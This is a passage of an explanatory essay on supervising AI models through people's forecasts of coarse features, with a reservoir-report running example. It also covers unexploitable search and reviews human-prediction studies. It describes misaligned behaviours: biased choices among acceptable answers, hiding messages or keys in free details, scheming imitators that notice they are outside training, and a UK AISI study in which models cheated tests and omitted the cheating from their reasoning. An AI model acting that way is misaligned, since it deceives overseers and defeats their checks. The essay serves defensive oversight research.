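$$\frac{0.001\times 0.8}{0.001\times 0.8 + 0.999\times 0.41} \approx 0.2\%$$

The check would flag 32 of the 40 bad answers to the authority's 40,000 questions, along with about 16,400 good ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take over 2,700 hours, and reviewers who find a problem once in 500 cases would probably stop looking carefully. A flag is weak evidence because bad answers are only about twice as likely as good ones to be flagged.

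The share of good answers that the check flags depends on whether the five forecasts miss independently. It might be as low as 10% if one cause, such as an unusually wet scenario, makes them all miss together, and it will be 50% if the misses never overlap.

The developers could flag an answer only if it misses at least three of the five forecasts. Fewer than 1% of good answers do, so false alarms would fall to about 340. But if misses are also independent for bad answers, and 80% of bad answers miss at least one forecast as before, only 13% miss three or more. The check would then catch about 5 of the 40 bad answers, and 1.5% of flagged answers would be bad.

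Features that appear in nearly every good answer help more. With five that each appear in 99.9% of good answers, the check would flag only 0.5% of good answers, and if it still caught 80% of bad ones, 14% of the flagged answers would be bad. Correct arithmetic might be such a feature. But few judgments about rivers are that certain, and an engineer who says 99.9% may be right only 95% of the time. By the earlier rule for random samples, to support the 99.9% for one feature, the developers would need about 3,000 known good answers, all with that feature.

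Forecasts are more useful for checking many answers at once. If engineers make one 90% forecast for each of 400 independent answers, about 40 forecasts should miss, and usually between 28 and 52 will. Sixty misses would be strong evidence that the model or the questions had changed. Very few misses would also be a warning, because a model that gives people the answer they think most likely will confirm nearly all of their forecasts. But a check on 400 answers won't reveal a fault that affects 1 answer in 1,000, because it adds less than one miss on average.

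However developers check a model's answers, they should keep some features out of training and use those for checking. If they train a model to show a fall in half of its answers, finding that proportion is no longer evidence that the answers are sound.

AI systems might eventually forecast better than people. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training an assistant to predict the results of experiments on another model. One experiment gives a model the same tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation, then measures whether the label lowers the quality of the model's work by more than a set amount. The plan calls for about 100,000 experiments, each written as a program and run on about 10,000 inputs, to produce roughly a trillion tokens of training data. Running the programs produces the correct answers without human labelling.

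Transluce had not yet built the assistant when it published the plan. If the assistant works, its forecasts could reduce false alarms when developers look for departures from a model's usual behaviour. The engineers would still have to forecast what a sound answer looks like, because experiments on a model show only what the model does.

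## How well people forecast what a model will do

Forecasts can serve as training targets or checks only if they are accurate enough. An engineer might predict the model's behaviour (the model will forecast a level of 55%), the correct answer (the level will really be 62%) or a property that any good answer would have (its figures will add up). Checks on a model's usual behaviour rely on the first kind of prediction, and training relies on the third. Most of the evidence concerns the first kind, and researchers have hardly measured the third.

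### Guessing where a model will succeed

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers call the rule behind these revisions the human generalisation function. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

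For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, they sometimes expected too much consistency. After Llama-2 70B correctly tracked some footballers as they swapped positions, people became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong.

To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to estimate people's beliefs. A belief *b* that one of the eight will be right scores *b* if it is right and 1 − *b* if it is wrong. The researchers gave wrong answers extra weight to represent serious mistakes, then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.5 for any model and any weight.

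When right and wrong answers counted equally, beliefs about GPT-4 scored 0.569, the highest of the eight models, and beliefs about Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last at 0.379 and Alpaca first at 0.392. This suggests that people can become more overconfident about more capable models, but the gap is small and depends on estimated beliefs rather than direct forecasts. All eight models scored below 0.5 under this second weighting, which is more worrying. The score is then close to the average doubt people had about answers that turned out to be wrong, so they were a little over 60% confident in those answers.

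An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't.

### Predicting a model's choices

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict choices that have no correct answer. Their 300 participants first made a series of decisions about money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average if it made the same decisions for a user. A prediction within 10% of the model's average earned a bonus. The results for four of the problems were:

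| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems where participants both made their own choice and predicted the model's, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to the model's. For the bet, people expected GPT-4o to bet more than they did, but it bet far less than they did. Individuals also projected their own preferences onto the model. In the first problem, each extra token a participant gave away was associated with a prediction about a third of a token higher.

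A second group of 300 people, who predicted other people's choices, did much better. Their average prediction for the first problem was off by about 4 tokens, compared with 17 for predictions of GPT-4o's choices. People who used AI more often were no better at predicting its choices.

The water authority's engineers would have an advantage over these participants, who saw the model's instructions but no examples of its choices. In the experiment, GPT-4o answered without reasoning. The experiment covered only one main model, so it doesn't show whether people find more capable models harder to predict.

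*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) looked at a coarse property of replies. Crowdworkers described what they would expect if they put the same question to a person or to an AI. Their expectations differed significantly, and the researchers hypothesised that people want more objective information from an AI. The language models, however, assumed that users wanted validation, as people often do when they talk to each other. The study compared people's expectations with the models' assumptions about users, not with the models' replies, so it gives no accuracy figure. But it suggests that engineers who expect a neutral report from a model could be systematically wrong.

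### Predicting answers from explanations

People might forecast better if they could read the model's explanations. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets people correctly infer how the model would answer related questions.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested how well people forecast a model's answers to yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

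Annotators who had passed a qualifying test read each explanation and judged which answer to a related question it implied, if any. When they inferred an answer, it matched the model's about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, so the more capable model was somewhat more predictable. But these figures leave out the roughly 40% of questions for which they thought the explanation implied no answer. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation.

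People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Their ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well an explanation predicted the model's answers. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, supplied the missing baseline by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to questions from the same collection, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could plausibly be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

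Accuracy varied widely with how the new question differed from the original. People were right more than 80% of the time when only a word such as "all" or "some" changed. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than a coin toss. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Forecasting in advance protects people from a persuasive output, but not from a persuasive explanation they read first.

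Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion in a much larger test, but with language models as the forecasters. They gave 18 models descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Five language models then predicted the answer to a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two details. The measure of success was the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

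$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model. They removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outside observer can't work out.

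The explanations became more useful as the open Qwen 3 models grew larger, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

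People may not benefit from explanations as much as language-model judges do. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 15 to 31 points. On the questions that people also answered, a language-model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but their task was narrower because it only involved judging what an explanation implied.

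Training can make a model better at forecasting another model's behaviour. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) introduced models that read a single reasoning text and predict whether the model that wrote it would give the same answer again, and whether a change to the question would change its answer. These forecasters did better than strong models that simply read the text, but they worked well only if they started as copies of the model they were predicting. Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. These results suggest that at least some of that information can be recovered, but only with special training, and that an engineer reading the same text wouldn't have access to it.

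### Forecasting the correct answer

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. People are fairly well calibrated on ordinary factual questions. In an online experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and believed they had answered 70% correctly. When they thought they were guessing, they were right 54% of the time. Every language model in the comparison was more confident than the participants.

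Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful for supervision. If water levels will fall in 60% of reservoirs, an engineer who forecasts a 60% chance of a fall for every reservoir is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which levels will fall.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested whether people could predict which of 100 possible advances in AI research would happen. Participants read packets of evidence about the advances and were right 73.0% of the time. GPT-4o, given the same evidence, was right 52.5% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

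Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how well people forecast what a good answer would look like, because whether an advance happens is a coarse feature of any correct account of what follows. Even with relevant expertise and well-organised evidence, the participants got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

Newer models can also forecast research results, though the study described here had no human group for comparison. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and gave probabilities for particular outcomes. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only the typical rate of such outcomes. The average forecast of six models that had read only the original paper and the registered plans scored 0.179.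 GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too high on average, while Claude Opus 5.5's were too low. A developer who used a single model in place of human forecasters would build that model's bias into the training targets.

None of these experiments asked people to forecast features of a good answer that they couldn't have produced themselves. Developers could measure how well people do this on the known set D, by having engineers forecast features of answers they haven't seen and comparing the forecasts with the known answers. The results would show how far to trust the engineers' forecasts on similar questions, but would be weaker evidence about D*, where a correct answer may surprise the experts.

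### Interpreting feedback based on a mistake

People's mistakes about AI are partly predictable. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues leaned towards their own choices when forecasting a model's. BERT could predict which answers would change people's beliefs about a model, scoring an AUC of 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. If developers know how an evaluator is mistaken, they may be able to allow for it.

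Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when developers can use people's beliefs about an AI's behavior to infer what those people value from their feedback. They consider beliefs about what the AI has already done, not forecasts. In one of their examples, a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for being there. But if developers know that the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp, they can treat the good marks as evidence that people value grasping.

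Let ξ stand for everything the AI did and *o* for what the evaluator saw. Each feature ω has a true strength λ_ω(ξ), a strength ε_ω(*o*) that the evaluator believes it has, and a weight *R*_ω that measures how much the evaluator values it. The true value of the behaviour and the evaluator's score are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

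Both sums use the same weights, so the evaluator has the right values and may be wrong only about the facts. The developers know the scores, have a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and want to find the weights. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this assumes that value is a weighted sum of features.

Suppose an engineer gives a report 2 points for each valley it covers and takes off 5 for a serious error in the water balance. The developers don't know these weights. The engineer scores three reports and misses the error in the third:

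| Report | True features (valleys, errors) | What the engineer believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −3 |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |

Without a correction, the developers match the scores to the true features. From Report A, they infer that a valley is worth 2. Reports B and C have the same true features and an average score of −0.5, so the best fit gives an error a weight of −2.5, half the weight the engineer actually gives it. A model trained on these weights would choose a report that covers three valleys but contains an error, worth 3.5, over an accurate report on one valley, worth 2, even though the engineer's own values make the first report worth only 1.

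With the correction, the developers match the scores to what the engineer believed. They infer from reports A and C that a valley without an error is worth 2, and from report B that an error subtracts 5. All three scores now fit exactly, and the developers can work out that report C is really worth −3 without the engineer having to find the error in it.

The correction depends on the developers being right about the engineer's beliefs. If they thought the engineer had noticed the error in report C but missed the one in B, the best fit would give an error a weight of +2.5. Training would then reward errors, which is worse than making no correction.

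### What stays ambiguous

Now suppose the engineer scores only reports A and C. Using the uncorrected method, the developers would conclude that errors don't matter, because reports with and without one get the same score. The corrected method would show them that the scores fit any weight on errors, whether the engineer hates them or likes them, because the engineer never believed either report contained one. The developers would then know that they still need to find out how the engineer weighs errors.

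Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of differences in true value that the feedback can't rule out. It is

$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

Here 𝒱 is the set of weights that the developers consider possible, and ℰ turns weights into scores using the evaluator's beliefs. The kernel, ker ℰ, contains the changes in weights that leave every score the same, and Λ turns those changes into differences in true value. If none of these changes affects the true value, the belief model is complete and the feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour.

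A belief model is certain to be complete if the true features of every behaviour are a combination of feature lists the evaluator believed at some point. The report that covers three valleys and contains an error has the features (3, 1), which equal twice (1, 0) plus (1, 1). Its value is therefore twice the score of report A plus the score of report B, or 4 − 3 = 1. The evaluator's beliefs can be inaccurate, but they must be varied enough to allow such combinations, and the developers must know what they are.

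Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. If the evaluator never notices a security vulnerability, values that reward vulnerabilities fit the feedback as well as the true values do. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one. The water authority could do the same by adding a few reports with obvious errors to those its engineers score.

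Prior knowledge can also replace feedback. In another of their examples, a child rates stories that have four features. Finding the weights takes four suitable stories, or three if the developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

### Covering the true belief model

Nobody has a complete list of the features an evaluator cares about, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. One belief model covers another if, for any weights allowed in the second, the first has weights that give the same true value to every behaviour and the same score to everything the evaluator sees. The covering model may use different features from the model it covers.

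Suppose the engineer considers only valleys and serious errors, but the developers track errors in inflow and errors in evaporation separately. The developers' model covers the engineer's because they can give each type of error a weight of −5. A model that tracked only valleys would not cover it, because it could not account for errors.

Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model is complete, any of its weights that reproduce the feedback also give the correct true values, so the developers don't need to know the engineer's real list of features. However, a covering model can be more ambiguous than the true one. If report B contained an inflow error, the engineer's score reveals the weight on inflow errors but not the weight on evaporation errors. To find that weight, the developers would need another report with an evaporation error that the engineer noticed. A model with thousands of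 features could require feedback on thousands of suitably varied cases, unless the developers could rule out many of the possible weights in advance.

A single linear formula guarantees covering if it converts the developers' features into the evaluator's for both the true and the believed strengths. In the example, the formula adds the two types of error. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest that large AI models could supply the features, because researchers have already used linear maps, called sparse autoencoders, to turn models' internal activations into features that people can interpret. An AI model would also have to represent what the evaluator believes, including the mistakes. A human simulator uses the same ability to earn good scores, but here the developers would use it to correct for the evaluator's mistakes.

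Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future research. In a fairly simple first test, developers could plant known errors in reports, have engineers score the reports, and check whether the belief model correctly predicts which errors the engineers miss. This would test the belief model only on errors that the developers know how to plant.

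## What coarse features leave unsupervised

A training signal that depends only on coarse features treats two outputs with the same features identically. Suppose a water authority asks a model for a program to control its pumps, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable versions, which differ in details such as variable names, comments and the order of steps. Picking out one version takes 1,000 bits. Twenty yes-or-no features, each present in half of the acceptable versions and independent of the others, can fix at most 20 of those bits. The other 980 are unsupervised, so 2⁹⁸⁰ versions share each combination of features and get the same training signal.

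Real forecasts usually constrain the output less. If 90% of acceptable versions have a feature, requiring it removes only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, of uncertainty, so twenty such features remove about 3 bits. The features that people forecast most confidently therefore tend to narrow the choice least. If the developers require only that half of all programs have a feature, any single program can still have it or lack it.

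Under the nearest-model formula, the original model's habits determine the free parameters. This is safe if those habits are harmless. But 980 bits are enough to hide seven 128-bit encryption keys in one program's spacing and variable names without changing any of the twenty features, and the guarantee for matching average features doesn't cover such details.

### Harm spread over many acceptable answers

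*Unexploitable search* calls this the exploitable search problem. It concerns tasks with many correct solutions, where no single failure would be catastrophic. A misaligned model could give a correct solution every time and still pick the ones that serve another aim.

Suppose the authority asks for 40 recommendations on where to put new river gauges. Each time there are eight equally good sites, but a gauge at one of them would miss the water that a certain company takes illegally. A model that chose at random would pick that site about 5 times in 40, while one biased in the company's favour could pick it all 40 times, and a reviewer who checked any one recommendation would find nothing wrong. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 2¹²⁰, but only somebody who knew about the company would think to look for the pattern.

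The post describes two versions of the problem. In the first, the model pursues a secret reward, as in the gauge example. In the second, it uses its choices to send hidden information. Solving the second would roughly solve the first, because a model that can't send much information through its choices also can't use them to pursue much of a secret reward.

The post's example is sound research advice that doesn't mention what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They argued that better judging would deal with it, because judges would prefer an answer that pointed out the oversight, as long as they could recognise the point once they saw it. The objection seems right about that example, but it doesn't apply to the gauges, where the harm comes from 40 choices that no single judge sees together, or to flaws that people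 can't recognise even after an explanation.

### A game that rewards unpredictability

If the model chose at random among the acceptable answers, it couldn't favour the company. A standard way to force such randomness in theoretical computer science is to pick a random hash function, which turns any output into a string of *k* bits, and accept only outputs whose string is all zeros. The model can't steer towards a particular answer, because the hash arbitrarily rules out nearly all of them.

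But the only general way to find an output that passes is to try outputs until one does. That takes about a million attempts when *k* is 20 and about 10²⁹⁵ when *k* is 980, the number of free bits in the pump program. Real programs may have thousands of free bits.

Developers could instead reward randomness directly. GFlowNets, for example, are models trained to produce each solution with a probability proportional to its reward. According to *Unexploitable search*, the ideal version is probably out of reach for most tasks. A model that falls short of it can look random without being safe. It could vary its variable names freely while putting the same security hole in every program.

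UK AISI's proposal is a game between two models, called Alice and Bob:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the test.
3. If the test doesn't label the output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only by producing an output with a similar score that the test doesn't label evil.

A test can label a program evil even when the program is acceptable. Suppose there are eight acceptable programs. With unlimited computation, Bob's best strategy is to pick one of the eight at random and label everything else evil. Alice then wins only if she produces the program Bob picked, which happens one time in eight. If Alice produced one of the eight only 5% of the time, Bob could always pick that one and win 95% of the time. At equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy, Alice therefore produces all eight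 equally often.

The post infers safety from randomness by assuming that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score. For instance, someone might be able to remove a flaw from a program without lowering its score much. It concludes that at least half of Alice's outputs at equilibrium would be good.

That conclusion needs the stronger assumption that each bad output has its own good partner. Suppose a program has ten places where a flaw could go unnoticed. For every flawless version, there are 1,023 similar versions with at least one flaw. If all 1,024 versions score equally well, a model that chooses among them at random will produce the flawless one less than 0.1% of the time.

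The game's equilibrium is also the ideal that GFlowNets aim for, so the game helps only if it is easier to play well. The post suggests limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe, such as "use the method from this paper". An output would count as evil if the prompt made it less likely. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from varying the names and would have to vary things that people can describe.

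### The objection that good behaviour would lose

A commenter argued that the game would make a well-behaved model worse. If Bob can use a test for insecure code, Bob can also reverse it and label secure code evil. An Alice that always wrote secure code would then lose whenever Bob could produce an insecure program with a similar score. Alice would do better by writing insecure code half the time, and the commenter saw no way to reduce that rate to almost zero.

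The reply was that a random choice among high-scoring answers would nearly always be good, so a model that always behaved well would already be close to equilibrium. The program with ten possible flaws shows that this depends on the task. A second part of the reply is more convincing. Few of Bob's tests would concern safety, and Alice would have to satisfy so many unrelated demands that it would be hard to serve the same hidden aim on every question. In the gauge example, this would stop the model from picking the company's site all 40 times. Even according to the reply, keeping the total rate of harmful answers low would take a much stronger assumption, which probably fails for hidden security holes in code.

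No one appears to have published a test of the game. In May 2025, UK AISI listed a formal definition of unexploitable search and experiments on it as open problems. The experiments would give models a task and a hidden aim, and compare the game with other ways of enforcing randomness. *Unexploitable search* suggests starting with a model trained to write code with security holes and checking whether the game brings the rate of holes back to normal. The game could fail in training if Alice and Bob shared a misaligned goal and cooperated.

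### Staying close to what a person would write

The same commenter preferred to penalise outputs that a person would be unlikely to produce. Developers would stop a model partway through an answer and have a person continue the answer as well and as safely as they could. The developers would train an imitator on many such continuations, then penalise the main model's KL divergence from the imitator.

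This penalty applies to every detail of the output, which a list of features does not cover. If a hidden message requires 128 particular bits where a person would have chosen at random, the penalty for sending it is 128 bits, or 89 nats. But the penalty is small for faults that people often produce by accident. If 1 in 100 human-written programs contains a certain security hole, the penalty for a model that always includes it is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

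*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of ideas by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, explains why people should sometimes continue the model's text rather than only write their own answers. An imitator trained only on complete human answers makes small mistakes. Halfway through an answer, a scheming imitator could notice these mistakes, conclude that no person wrote the text and that it therefore can't be in training, and stop imitating. If the training data often includes people continuing text that an AI started, the mistakes no longer show that the imitator is outside training. The forecasts in imitative generalisation mostly avoid the problem because each is a single probability, so the imitator has no earlier part of its answer to recognise.

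The post estimates that collecting human continuations about 200 words long would cost less than ten times as much as collecting complete human answers. When the imitator serves as a standard for another model, the text is more obviously not human, so the continuations might have to be much shorter, which would raise the cost.

UK AISI replied that the human-continuation method ties the model to human ability and needs a constant supply of new human samples. It wanted a method for AI research at a level where sufficiently capable people and new samples might both be unavailable. If it had cheap access to such people, it might prefer this method.

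The need for new samples may be hard to avoid. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose the authority's operators would never open every sluice gate during a flood, but the imitator has seen few floods and gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. The operators' divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator appears to be a very good match. A model that opens the gates in 1 flood in 1,000 has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operators.

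Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator must consider the rule "act like the operators until something unprecedented happens, then maximise reward". This rule fits the past exactly as well as "act like the operators", just as restriction orders fitted the reservoir records as well as rainfall did. The imitator therefore has to give the longer rule some probability, which depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe. If it takes 300 extra bits, a model that follows the rule incurs a penalty of at most about 300 bits, or 208 nats, over its lifetime. More human data doesn't lower the imitator's probability for the rule until the unprecedented event occurs.

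They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model while penalising its divergence from Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that predicts text. The base model still assigns some probability to simple behaviour, and the trained model exploited this. The results were bad but not catastrophic. As an alternative, they propose an imitator that asks people for help when it is uncertain. The exact version would take too much computation to run, so nobody has tested it. Collecting human continuations of the model's latest outputs serves a similar purpose, because it shows the imitator what people do in situations the model has just reached.

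The worry about human ability seems overstated if the penalty is mild. In 2022, *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* tested chess and Go programs that searched for good moves but were penalised for diverging from an imitator of human players. The programs played better than the imitator alone and predicted strong players' moves more accurately. A model can therefore improve on its human examples under a penalty, but the penalty still counts against good moves that no person would consider.

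### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one. Its best-known move was the 37th of the second game. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

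Google announced after the match that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human", and Google DeepMind still gives this figure. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, says in a Google Arts & Culture exhibit that the odds came from AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo had learned which moves were plausible from the games of human experts, so the figure is a machine's estimate of what people would do, rather than a count of human games or a forecast by people.

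The odds also refer to only one point on the board. There may have been many other unlikely moves, so the chance that a professional would play some surprising move was higher than those odds. Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Two moves at those odds decided games in a five-game match.

Suppose the developers had trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning minus *c* times its KL divergence from human play. By the formula for the nearest model, it would play move 37 half the time only if the move raised its chance of winning by

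$$c\,\ln 9{,}999 \approx 9.2\,c$$

compared with its other options. If *c* is 0.01, the move has to add 9.2 percentage points. If *c* is 0.1, it has to add 92, which is impossible in any game that isn't already nearly lost.

Coarse features need not count against good surprises. Move 37 would have counted against AlphaGo if the forecast had been that professionals would recognise the move as sensible, but not if the forecasts had been that the move would be legal and that AlphaGo would win the game. Developers who want to allow good surprises should therefore choose features that concern consistency or results, not style. Results are often unavailable for D*, so developers may have to rely on consistency. Flagging move 37 for review would not have prevented its rejection, because the commentators were the natural reviewers and they took it for a mistake.

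Ordinary preference training already favours familiar responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and others that annotators tend to prefer responses that a base model is more likely to produce, even among equally correct ones. Collecting more preferences doesn't remove this bias, because even a perfect estimate of what annotators prefer will include it. But the paper also found that fine-tuned models can be too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the data. Unusual answers are also often bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls when its likelihood is very high or very low.

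### Finer features or better forecasts

Finer features leave fewer free parameters, but people forecast them less accurately. The nearest-model formula makes it possible to say when a finer feature is worth adding. Write *q* for the distribution of sound answers, *p*₀ for the original model, *m* for people's forecast of the features, and *p* for the model after training. Because *p* takes its features from *m* and its details from *p*₀, its divergence from sound answers splits into two parts:

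$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q_\varphi\,\|\,m) + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(y\mid\varphi)\,\|\,p_0(y\mid\varphi))\big]$$

Here *q*_φ is how often each feature value occurs in sound answers. The first part measures people's errors about the features, and the second measures the original model's errors about everything else. A finer feature moves some of the error from the second part to the first, so it improves the model's average accuracy only if people forecast that feature better than the original model does.

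Suppose 60% of sound reports for a valley show a fall in the reservoir, and half of those falls are severe. The model shows a fall in 20% of its reports, of which 40% are severe. The engineers forecast a fall with a probability of 50%, but they have never seen a severe one and think that only 10% of falls would be. The errors, in nats, are:

| Forecasts used in training | Error on direction | Error on severity | Total |
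|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Direction and severity | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The forecast of direction removes over 90% of the error, but the forecast of severity restores most of it. The developers could discover this by testing both the model's and the engineers' predictions on D.

The calculation assumes that the model's errors are accidental. If the model might be exploiting its free parameters, a feature can be worth including because it blocks something dangerous, even if it hardly changes the average error. Almost every acceptable pump program will send no data outside the authority, so requiring this fixes very few of the 1,000 bits. But the requirement prevents a whole class of harm, and an engineer can forecast this feature with confidence. Developers therefore need to consider what a misaligned model would do, as well as how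 many bits each feature fixes.

### Pressure to look ordinary

Training on forecasts rewards a model for producing what people expect. If its best answer is surprising, it can earn a higher reward by giving a more conventional one. It can also change only the features that people forecast and leave the rest of its behaviour as it was. No experiment seems to have measured this with human forecasts, but a related one penalised a model for diverging from an earlier version of itself.

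Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI described it in June 2026, in *Preliminary investigation*. They gave open models coding problems that were almost too hard to solve, told them about ways to cheat the tests, and asked them not to cheat. The models learned to cheat anyway during reinforcement learning. Olmo-3-32b usually described the cheating in its written reasoning when trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty didn't stop the cheating, but the model left it out of its reasoning much more often. This happened in all three repetitions, although the penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the training loss. Qwen-2.5-32b often left the cheating out even without the penalty, and almost always did with it.

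A likely explanation is that these models could cheat without reasoning about it first. The reward then didn't depend on what the reasoning contained, and the penalty pulled the reasoning back towards what the original model would have written. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of misleading reasoning. A small extra penalty for reasoning that didn't match the code made the reasoning honest, but the models kept cheating. The models with honest reasoning also did worse on other tests of misalignment, so how ordinary a model looks doesn't always match how well it behaves.

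Something similar could happen if the water authority trained a model on features of its reports. If people forecast that a sound report would mention uncertainty and discuss evaporation, the model might write reports that did both but contained the same bad estimates as before.

### What held-out features can show

Developers can keep some features out of training and use them only for checking. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post about training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, recounts an example by Matt MacDermott that shows what this can achieve. Suppose 10% of the training methods that developers might try produce an aligned model. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the developers train on the test, misaligned models learn to pass it, and a pass says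 almost nothing. If they use it only at the end and discard every model that fails, then the share of passing models that are aligned is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.1} = 50\%$$

They would have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passed.

This assumes that the test still works as well on models trained with other features. According to the post, a held-out check helps only to the extent that it catches things the training signals miss. Suppose the authority trains on whether inflow, outflow and storage add up, and holds out whether the monthly figures add up to the annual ones. A model that learned to make its figures add up would probably pass both. If 60% of misaligned models passed the test instead of 10%, only 14% of the models that passed would be aligned. A held-out feature with a different basis, such as whether forecasts for neighbouring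 valleys agree, would be more informative.

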